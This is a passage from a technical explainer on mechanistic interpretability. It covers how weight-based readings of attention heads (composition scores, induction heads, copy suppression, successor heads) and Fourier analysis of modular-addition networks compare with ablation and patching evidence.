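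With two heads in the same layer, the model got every example right. One head copied both names. The other had a mixed set of eigenvalues, half of them positive and half complex with negative real parts, and its output pointed mostly from the wrong name towards the right one. When the model adds the two outputs, the contributions to the wrong name roughly cancel. Adhikari notes that the roles aren't fully separate, since the second head's output also partly favours both names. Still, the head with the middling copying score was mainly responsible for telling the names apart, which the pure copier could not have done alone.

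### Measuring how strongly two heads connect

A later head can read an earlier head's output into its queries, its keys or its values, and researchers speak of Q-, K- and V-composition accordingly. The composition score for keys is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}$$

where 1 marks the earlier head and 2 the later one. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, a measure of a matrix's overall size. For queries, the transpose of $W_{QK}^2$ takes the place of $W_{QK}^2$, and for values $W_{OV}^2$ does. If the later head reads only directions in which the earlier head never writes, the score is 0. If each head used just one direction, the score would be the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ignoring its sign.

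Random matrices overlap a little by chance, with a typical score of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in a residual stream with $d$ dimensions, or 0.036 for $d$ = 768. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" includes a diagram of the composition between heads in a two-layer attention-only model. In the published version, a single first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous token, fed into the keys of several second-layer heads, and there was hardly any other composition. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later published a correction saying that a bug in a linear-algebra library had hidden some of the composition.

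The library saved time by moving factors from one end of a matrix product to the other. That is legitimate for eigenvalues, as above, but it changes the Frobenius norm. For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $AB$ is all zeros and has norm 0, while $BA$ has norm 1. The library actually computed how much the later head's queries draw on the subspace from which the earlier head moved its data. That quantity happens to be large for exactly the kind of pair that Elhage and colleagues went on to describe, and it filtered out other kinds. The corrected diagram keeps the strong link to the previous-token head and also shows that two second-layer heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

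### Testing paths through two heads

V-composition was weak in this model by the score, but a weak score for each pair doesn't settle whether the pairs matter together. When one head moves information from position A to B and a later head moves it from B to C, the two act like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. So they removed all the two-head paths at once and measured the loss. Since these paths exist only in the expanded equations, with no activation of their own to overwrite, this took several runs on the same text:

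1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The logits now contain only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same fixed patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2. Those outputs came from heads that read nothing but embeddings, so the logits now include all paths through one head and none through two. Save the new head outputs and record the loss.
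4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3. The logits now also include the paths through two heads, which in a two-layer model completes the calculation.

The two-head paths account for the fall in loss between steps 3 and 4, which was small. Elhage and colleagues concluded that they should focus on the direct path and the single heads, particularly those in the second layer. In this case the score was consistent with the ablation.

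The test measures only V-composition, because fixing the attention patterns keeps all the Q- and K-composition that went into producing them. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger models, but a model may not need to be large for them to matter. Adhikari trained a model with two layers and one head in each on the names task, then subtracted the first head's output from just one of the second head's three inputs at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% when the subtraction was from the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. A 100% drop is worse than guessing between the two names, so the subtraction probably also gave the second head inputs unlike any it had received in training. Still, V-composition was clearly important in this model, which is much smaller than the one in which it hardly mattered.

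### Induction heads

The K-composition in the two-layer model has a specific job, which is to continue sequences that have already appeared in the text. Heads that do this are called induction heads. Suppose a text mentions "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Durs" again:

- At the first "ley", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one step back and writes into the stream that the preceding token was "urs".
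- At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token. The query matches the key at "ley", because that key now contains "urs".
- The induction head's OV circuit copies what it attends to, so the logit of "ley" goes up.

If there is no earlier occurrence to find, the head attends to the start token and does nothing much.

If this account is right, the part of the induction head's QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head should have mostly positive eigenvalues, because it matches identical tokens. The OV circuit should too, because it copies. When Elhage and colleagues plotted their heads by these two statistics, every induction head was in the extreme corner where both are high. They argued that this result was not circular, even though they had picked out the induction heads for their large K-composition. A matrix product can be large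 and still have negative eigenvalues, and K-composition does not constrain the OV circuit.

They then ran the model on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, with the sequence repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help on such text. The induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. This is good evidence that the heads can do induction, but the model would practically never meet such inputs. The result doesn't show how much the heads contribute on normal text, or whether their keys depend only on the previous-token head.

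Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, give a reason to be careful when judging how much any one head contributes. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to label images of written characters, given two labelled examples in the prompt. The model reached 99.99% accuracy, and all its second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour. Removing any one of these heads made almost no difference, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Yet with only the strongest second-layer head left on, the model still scored 98%. Without the strongest head, the weaker ones together reached about the same score.

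The connections between heads were also redundant. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough to raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. A composition score could therefore correctly indicate a strong link between two heads even if cutting that link had no visible effect.

A copying score can't distinguish heads that copy one token from heads that seem to carry a whole word of several tokens, because the OV circuit covers only a head's effect on the next token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates the two by patching a head's output into a new text. If only the next copied token becomes more likely, the head copies tokens. If the token after that also becomes more likely, the head probably carries the whole word.

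### What the simple account of induction leaves out

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test of an account like the one above. Any claim about how a network works implies that some of its activations don't matter for the behaviour. The experimenter resample-ablates all of those activations at once and checks whether the behaviour persists.

A follow-up post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. It measures the model's loss on web text, only at tokens after which induction tends to help. The loss there is 0.160, and replacing the outputs of the model's two induction heads with their outputs on other text raises it to 0.213. The post judges an explanation by how much of this 0.053 gap is recovered when the induction heads receive only the information that the explanation allows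 them.

| What the induction heads may use | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: embeddings for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also every first-layer head, with its average attention to the current token (and, for keys, the previous one) | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
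| Also the real attention patterns of four first-layer heads, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three tokens again, but for queries three of those heads count as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first three numeric columns each show results with only one input restricted, and the last shows results with all three restricted. The simple account recovers only about a third of the gap. It does worst on the queries, which the textbook explanation treats as trivial.

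Each refinement adds something that the other first-layer heads do. Many of them attend partly to their own position, which changes each token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads' weights have adjusted to that change. Going back three tokens allows matches on longer patterns, such as "D" followed by "urs" instead of "urs" alone. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention patterns vary greatly between texts, but all the copies have the same embedding, so the output is nearly the same as if the heads had attended to the current position. This is why the version in the last row still recovers 86% while making a more specific claim than the one that recovers 91%.

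So reading the weights had identified a real connection and the right kind of behaviour, but the connection accounted for well under half of what the heads contributed, even at positions chosen to favour it.

### Composition scores in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a harder test for composition scores. Researchers had already used activation patching to find which of its heads handle indirect object identification, so the scores could be compared with those results. Head L3H0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) detects that a name has occurred before and passes this information to several inhibition heads, including L7H9 and L8H6. These stop the mover head L9H9 from attending to the repeated name, and L9H9 copies the other name to the output.

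In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed composition scores for pairs of heads in this known circuit. The pairs did not reliably score higher than random heads. Merullo and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues as reporting the same difficulty.

A working channel between two heads can have a lower composition score than random matrices would if it takes up only a small part of each head. Suppose each head uses 64 directions equally strongly, and exactly one direction is common to both. The norm of the product is 1 and each head's norm is 8, so the score is 1/64, or about 0.016. Random matrices would score about 0.036.

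Merullo and colleagues dealt with this by splitting each matrix with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part reads one direction, writes one direction and has a strength $s_i$. They then computed the composition score of each part separately. In the made-up example, the shared part would score 1/8 and the other 63 would score zero. The real heads showed a similar pattern. One part of L8H6 had a composition score with L9H9 five standard deviations above the average for L8H6's parts. L3H0 communicated with the inhibition heads mainly through two of its parts.

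They checked these channels by deleting single parts from the weights and measuring, on the names task, L9H9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. Deleting the highest-scoring part of one inhibition head generally cut this difference by 7 to 14%, but had little effect in L7H3. When they instead kept only one part per inhibition head, the average difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 with the highest-scoring parts and to 0.04 with the parts that had the largest $s_i$. The strongest part of a head's weights therefore mattered less for this task than the highest-scoring part.

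The channel carries a signal about position. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a scaled copy of the direction that its high-scoring part writes. The scale determined whether L9H9 attended less to the first name or the second, regardless of what the names were. Doing the same with random heads or other parts had no such effect. Patching the inhibition channel between prompts cut the logit difference by 97.5% and made the model switch to the other name 35% of the time.

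These are good results for a reading that starts from weights, but splitting the matrices did not help with K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, the case where the score had first looked useful. It also required knowing in advance which heads to examine. Nor does it carry over directly to models with rotary position embeddings, which apply a position-dependent rotation between the query and key matrices, so there is no single QK product to compute.

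When Merullo and colleagues searched for new connections from earlier heads to L9H9, the highest-scoring one, from L8H3, had a weak effect in every test they ran. No earlier study had linked the two heads. On the names task, deleting the high-scoring part of L8H3 changed the attention measure by less than 0.01. On other text, L8H3 attends to plausible continuations. After "I am reading the", for example, it gives an earlier "book" about 35% of its attention, against about 5% for a noun that does not fit the verb. Pushing the stream along the direction that L8H3's high-scoring part writes raised L9H9's attention to such tokens only from 9% to 12% on average, and inconsistently.

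### Copy suppression, the fullest check of a weight reading

Most studies check a weight reading on one narrow task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, set out to explain what head L10H7 of GPT-2 Small does on web text in general. Earlier work had found that it lowers the logit of the correct answer on the names task, which seemed perverse. Their explanation is that it counters careless copying. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because the word has just occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves room for "war". (The same mechanism can hide the effect of ablating an earlier copying head, since there is then less for L10H7 to suppress.)

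They first analyzed the weights, using the output of GPT-2 Small's first MLP in place of the raw token embeddings because that MLP transforms the embeddings a good deal. In the resulting OV circuit, 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues asked what the head attends to when the model is already predicting some token. They used that token's unembedding vector as the query and compared all possible keys. In 95.7% of rows the largest entry was on the diagonal, which means the head attends most strongly to the predicted token itself. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that matched similar vectors might produce the same pattern. To check for this, they repeated the calculation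 with the token's ordinary representation as the query, and the diagonal stood out much less.

Both figures describe idealised inputs. On real web text, McDougall and colleagues looked at cases where L10H7 gave more than 10% of its attention to a token. In 78.2% of them, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most, a little below the 84.7% from the weights, so the OV reading carried over well. When the attended token was in the top ten but not first, the most suppressed token was usually closely related to it, such as its plural or capitalised form.

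A match like this still doesn't show how much of the head's work copy suppression accounts for. To measure that, they designed an ablation that deletes everything the head does except the proposed mechanism:

1. At each position, split the head's output into one vector for each earlier token it attends to, keeping the attention weights that the head actually used.
2. Reduce each vector to its component along the unembedding direction of the attended token, and keep it only if it lowers that token's logit.
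3. Rank the earlier tokens by how strongly the model is already predicting them, by applying the unembedding matrix to the stream just before the head. Keep the vectors for the top 5% and replace all others with their averages.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the intact model's output and the altered one, averaged over web text.

In the example, all that survives at the word "and" is the push against "love". For comparison, they replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the logits with its average. The share of the head's effect that the mechanism preserves is

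$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\%$$

Restricting only what the head writes (step 2) preserves 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens count (step 3) preserves 95.2%. The full procedure preserves 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head matters most.

This is still an unusually complete account of one component, but 76.9% should be compared with the results for other heads. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, the share was above 50% for many of them, so even a head with a quite different job would score well above zero. The result also depends heavily on the metric. The procedure recovers 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but summing the absolute changes in loss across cases gives only 45%. L10H7 harms the prediction almost as often as it helps, and these effects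 largely cancel in the net figure.

The bigger weakness is in predicting attention. Step 3 filters the tokens but uses the head's real attention weights, so the 95.2% does not test whether the QK reading can predict those weights. McDougall and colleagues separately recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the stream along that token's unembedding vector, which is what the head would read if the idealised QK circuit were accurate. This preserved just 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61%.

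So a component of the residual stream orthogonal to the unembedding direction also helps determine where the head attends. The researchers don't know what this component represents, but they think it serves the same mechanism, because in most of the worst failures the head was attending to capitalised words, which looked like copy suppression that the approximation had missed. The weights of L10H7 therefore predicted what the head writes well, but only partly predicted when it acts.

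### One OV circuit, several behaviours

L10H7 has one main job, and a score designed for that job describes it fairly well. Other heads are harder to describe this way. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that move one step along an ordered sequence, so that attending to "Monday" promotes "Tuesday". As in the analysis of L10H7, they gave the OV circuit the first MLP's output instead of the raw embedding. They tested heads on numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences. A head passes on a token if it promotes the next item more than any other item in the same sequence, and they call it a successor head if it passes on more than half the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

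Then they took the head with the highest score in Pythia-1.4B and measured what it does on 128 random passages from the model's training data. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and recorded the change in loss. Incrementing, such as predicting "15" after "14- and", was the largest category and accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. Other categories were acronyms, such as predicting the opening letters of "MRCT" after "Medical Research Council Technology (", copying, and promoting a later item in a sequence that was not the very next one, such as "third" after "first". Another 28.7% fitted none of their categories.

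The head does all of this with the same OV circuit, and the result depends on which token it attends to. The successor score could not have revealed the acronyms, because it compares only items within a sequence and excludes the column for a word like "Council". A wider look at the weights showed that, among ordinal words, the OV circuit generally favours later items over earlier ones, which fits the cases where the head skips ahead.

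The categories are based on which tokens the head attended to and what came next, so they show that there was an opportunity for each behaviour when the head helped, but not quite that the head performed it. In a separate experiment, Gould and colleagues found that the model does need its successor heads to number the items in a list.

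## Fourier frequencies present in the weights and frequencies the network uses

Nobody can run a language model on every possible passage, so claims about what its attention heads do always rest on a sample. Small networks trained on modular addition don't have this problem. Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and chooses among 113 answers. There are only 12,769 pairs, so a researcher can run the network on all of them, and a claim about use or causal load can cover every input. The weights are also unusually easy to interpret after a Fourier transform splits them into frequencies.

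### Splitting a table into frequencies

The embedding gives each of the 113 numbers a vector, so one coordinate of the embedding is a list of 113 weights. Any such list is a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles over the list, and that whole number is the wave's frequency. The amount of a wave in a list is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the sum of the wave's squared entries. A short list such as (6, 3, 0, −1) can be split into waves by hand.

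| Wave | Values | Amount in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | (6 + 3 + 0 − 1)/4 = 2 |
| Frequency 1, cosine | 1, 0, −1, 0 | (6 − 0)/2 = 3 |
| Frequency 1, sine | 0, 1, 0, −1 | (3 + 1)/2 = 2 |
| Frequency 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | (6 − 3 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1 |

Adding the waves in these amounts gives the list back. For example, its first entry is 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 6. Frequency 1 has strength √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6, and frequency 2 has strength 1.

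A list of 113 weights can be written as the sum of a constant and waves at 56 frequencies. Repeating the calculation for every coordinate of the embedding and combining the strengths in the same way (square, add, take the root) gives one strength per frequency, which together form the embedding's Fourier spectrum. Every table has a spectrum, but in a table of random numbers the strength is spread fairly evenly across frequencies, so a spectrum concentrated in a handful of them needs explaining.

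### How a few frequencies give the answer

At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes a point on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The point's coordinates are $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the wrap-around comes free because an extra 113 is a whole number of turns. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the two angles, school trigonometry gives the cosine of their sum from products of the coordinates:

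$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

A similar identity gives the sine. For each candidate answer $c$, the network can then compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and add it to the logit of $c$. This cosine is 1 for the right answer and below 1 for all others.

One frequency is enough in principle to pick out the right answer, but some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If the network adds the cosines for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the wrong answer gets about 1.4.

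*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the paper's formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other answer.

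### Six frequencies in the embedding, five in use

The five frequencies above come from a real network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs for *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), when it rather abruptly learned those too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

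After training, six frequencies were strong in the embedding, but only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) appeared to matter in the rest of the network. Nanda and colleagues named these five the key frequencies. The matrix that takes the MLP neurons to the logits, $W_L = W_U W_{\text{out}}$, has one row per answer, so it can also be decomposed into frequencies. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduce this matrix with an error of less than 0.55% of its norm. The sixth frequency is practically absent from it.

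So a comparison of two weight matrices already suggested that one frequency was idle. Nanda and colleagues then tested this by running the network and altering its activations or logits:

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten MLP directions that $W_L$ reads at the key frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
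| Delete those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions this network does worse than guessing. Deleting any single key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. In four more training runs, the network ended up with three or four key frequencies, which mostly differed from run to run. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting everything else lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

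The improvements are large as percentages but tiny in absolute terms, since a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means the network is nearly certain of the right answer. They still show that the other frequencies were adding slightly harmful noise.

The spectrum of a single component can mislead, as the attention heads show. Each head's attention pattern follows a wave of a single frequency: 35 for head 0, 52 for head 2, and 42 for heads 1 and 3. Heads 0 and 2 multiply their attention wave by a wave in the embedding, which yields the products that the trigonometric identity needs. But the waves of heads 1 and 3 have opposite signs and the heads' OV circuits are nearly the same, so the waves cancel and the two heads together only amplify the embedding. Someone who looked at head 1 alone would infer a multiplication at frequency 42 that the pair does not carry out.

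### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the cleanup phase

Nanda and colleagues used these ablations to define two measures they could track throughout training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits keep only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, so it measures how well the general solution would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed from the logits. Removing these five frequencies should make the general solution fail but barely affect a memorised table of answers, which should be spread over all frequencies.

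Training fell into three phases:

- Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fell together. The network was fitting the training pairs without the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network's answers on the training pairs were coming to depend on the key frequencies.
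- Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000. Test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply. The spectra of the embedding and of $W_L$ became much more concentrated.

The general solution was therefore in the weights, and already influencing the output, thousands of epochs before the network could answer new pairs. The memorised structure was still present and outweighed the general solution on those pairs. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything but the key frequencies during this period, the network generalised earlier than it did intact. From test accuracy alone, someone would have concluded that the Fourier structure was absent, and from the weights alone they might have concluded that the network could add.

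Weight decay, a constant pull of the weights towards zero, probably drives the cleanup. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the general solution, so once both fit the training data, weight decay favours the general one. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Restricted loss is limited as a warning signal because computing it requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network.

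*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cleanup in single neurons of a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23. Early in training, every neuron contains a mixture of frequencies that grow at different speeds. The frequency that comes to dominate a neuron is usually the one that, by chance, started out largest and with its input and output waves best aligned, which also explains why different training runs end up with different key frequencies. Weight decay then removes the other frequencies. On this account, the memorised structure consists of leftover frequencies inside the same neurons that perform the addition, rather than a separate circuit. The timing differs somewhat from the transformer's, since the total size of the weights was still growing when the smaller network began to generalise. He and colleagues also trained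 on 75% of the pairs, so the two studies may describe slightly different processes.

### The same circles, different computations

A spectrum shows which waves a table contains, but a network can combine the same waves in more than one way. He and colleagues replaced the function that each neuron in their trained network applies to its input, leaving every weight, and therefore the spectrum, unchanged. With the absolute value $|x|$ or the square $x^2$ in place of the original cut-off at zero, the network still got every pair right. With $x$ or $x^3$, its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers. The cut-off function equals $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12|x|$, and the $x$ parts cancel across neurons, so the network had been relying on the $|x|$ part.

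Training can also produce different computations from similar embeddings. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed, uniform attention that could only add the two embeddings. Both learned to place the numbers on circles and answered perfectly.

Zhong and colleagues call the method described so far the clock algorithm. It adds the two angles, which requires multiplication that attention can supply. The alternative, the pizza algorithm, takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 0 and 1 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so finding the nearest line gives the answer. This takes only an absolute value, which is easy to build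 from ordinary neurons. The method is weak on pairs that sit opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the sums differ.

The two algorithms give different logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes the pizza network less confident as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues looked for this factor using several measurements.

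Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on $a-b$. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs $(a,b)$ with the same $a-b$, averaged over the values of $a-b$ and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the logit depends only on $a-b$ and close to 1 if $a-b$ has no effect on it. The network with uniform attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

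Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of $a$ and in that of $b$. The responses differ in the clock algorithm, which multiplies terms from the two embeddings, and match in the pizza algorithm, which averages the embeddings. Gradient symmetricity was 99% in the network with uniform attention and 33% in the other network.

Circle isolation intervenes on the network by deleting all but one circle from the embedding and running it again. With one circle, the network with uniform attention got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In the other network, accuracy after isolation did not depend on $a-b$.

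The pizza network also had circles it barely used. Its embedding had six circles, three main ones and a partner for each at double the frequency. Numbers opposite each other on a main circle are neighbours on its partner, so the partner can make up for the main circle's weakness on those pairs. Yet the three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for the three partners alone. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners helped early in training and that weight decay later pruned the connections that used them, leaving the circles in the embedding.

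These partners weaken the comparison of spectra as evidence that the network doesn't use the sixth frequency in Nanda and colleagues' embedding. A partner circle enters at one frequency and contributes to the logits at half of it, so an embedding frequency can be missing from $W_L$ and still affect the logits. The ablations are stronger evidence, because deleting waves in the inputs $a$ and $b$ would also have removed a partner's contribution, yet the loss went down.

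When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed attention from uniform to ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Many networks with perfect accuracy used neither algorithm. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and some of the rest placed the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions.

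### Is it one algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that a number's remainders on division by 7 and 13 determine the number up to multiples of 91. For instance, if the remainder is 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, the number is 10, up to multiples of 91. A prime modulus has no smaller divisors to use in this way, but a neuron with a single frequency does something similar. It is active when the answer lies in a certain stretch of that frequency's circle, and the numbers in that stretch form a set. Another frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so its stretch contains a different set, and only the right answer is in all of the sets.

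Their evidence covers many more networks than the earlier work did. In MLPs with one to four layers, they could replace every neuron's input with the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers this worked only in the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in $a+b$. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus for clocks, pizzas and MLPs.

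*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and looked at the values entering the MLP neurons, grouping the neurons by frequency. If the clock network had already added the angles by then, the input pairs should form the rim of a circle. Instead, they formed a filled disc in both networks, as averaging two points on a circle would produce, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. Neurons in both networks were also most active when $a$ was close to $b$. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the inputs that neurons responded to most were almost identically distributed for the two kinds of attention. The researchers conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

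The two sides measured different places in the network. The disc is strong evidence against the claim that attention has finished adding the angles before the MLP. It doesn't explain away the logits, where 0.17 and 0.85 are a large difference in how the finished answer depends on $a-b$. Two networks can begin with the same disc and even out the dependence on $a-b$ to different degrees afterwards. The shared template is probably right as far as it goes, but it is too general to predict which pairs a damaged network will get wrong. The pizza formula does predict that. (Fourier analysis extends to other kinds of group multiplication, where researchers have had a similar argument.)

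Attention does not seem to be necessary for clock-like logits either. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained MLPs with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, giving the two numbers as separate inputs. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run. This agrees with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found that MLPs receiving the two embeddings side by side form a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc and show hardly any dependence on $a-b$. Sager and colleagues also warn against judging by goodness of fit, because waves in $a+b-c$ explain 81% of the variance even in artificial logits made with the pizza formula. Adding the pizza terms to the fit is a better test. It raised the explained variance by 0.19 for the artificial logits and by at most 0.0012 for their networks.

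A network may not carry out its algorithm exactly, even when nobody disputes what the algorithm is. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) examined Nanda and colleagues' network at positions between the 113 numbers, where no real input falls. If the network multiplied exactly, moving an input around a tiny circle would move the result around a tiny circle. Instead, the result typically followed an ellipse about two to two and a half times as long as it was wide, and in some regions it moved in the opposite direction. On held-out pairs, the amount of distortion was almost unrelated to how clearly the network's output favored the right answer.

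### Removing frequencies one at a time and together

Ablating one frequency can give a very different impression from ablating several. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113. Such a network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single internal state. Six frequencies dominated the embedding, the internal states and the unembedding. Deleting any one of them from the unembedding left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, so no single frequency was essential. But when Rangamani deleted them cumulatively, accuracy was 100% after two deletions, 87.3% after three, 28.3% after four, 6.2% after five and 0.9%, which is chance, after all six.

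This may not contradict the transformer result, where every key frequency mattered, because Nanda and colleagues measured loss, whereas Rangamani counted correct answers. Loss can rise many times over from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ without changing any answer. The redundancy resembles that of the induction heads that researchers could remove one at a time with almost no drop in performance.

None of these ablations shows whether strength in the weights is a better guide than picking frequencies at random. Sager and colleagues ran that control. They ranked the 15 frequencies of their networks by strength in the first layer's weights, without using any data, and then kept or removed the top few. For comparison they did the same with randomly drawn frequencies, 20 draws per network. They tested networks from ordinary training and networks from a modified procedure that gives every neuron in the first hidden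 layer an equally large learning signal. With six frequencies, the average test accuracies over five runs were:

| Training | Keep top 6 | Keep random 6 | Remove top 6 | Remove random 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 40% | 19% | 62% |
| Equalised | 69% | 43% | 46% | 71% |

The ranking beat chance in every run, for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14. It is a useful guide, but unlike in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the frequencies don't divide cleanly into used and unused. Removing even randomly chosen frequencies does damage. In the equalised networks, which pass the same checks for the Fourier algorithm, the weights are a less clear guide to which frequencies matter.

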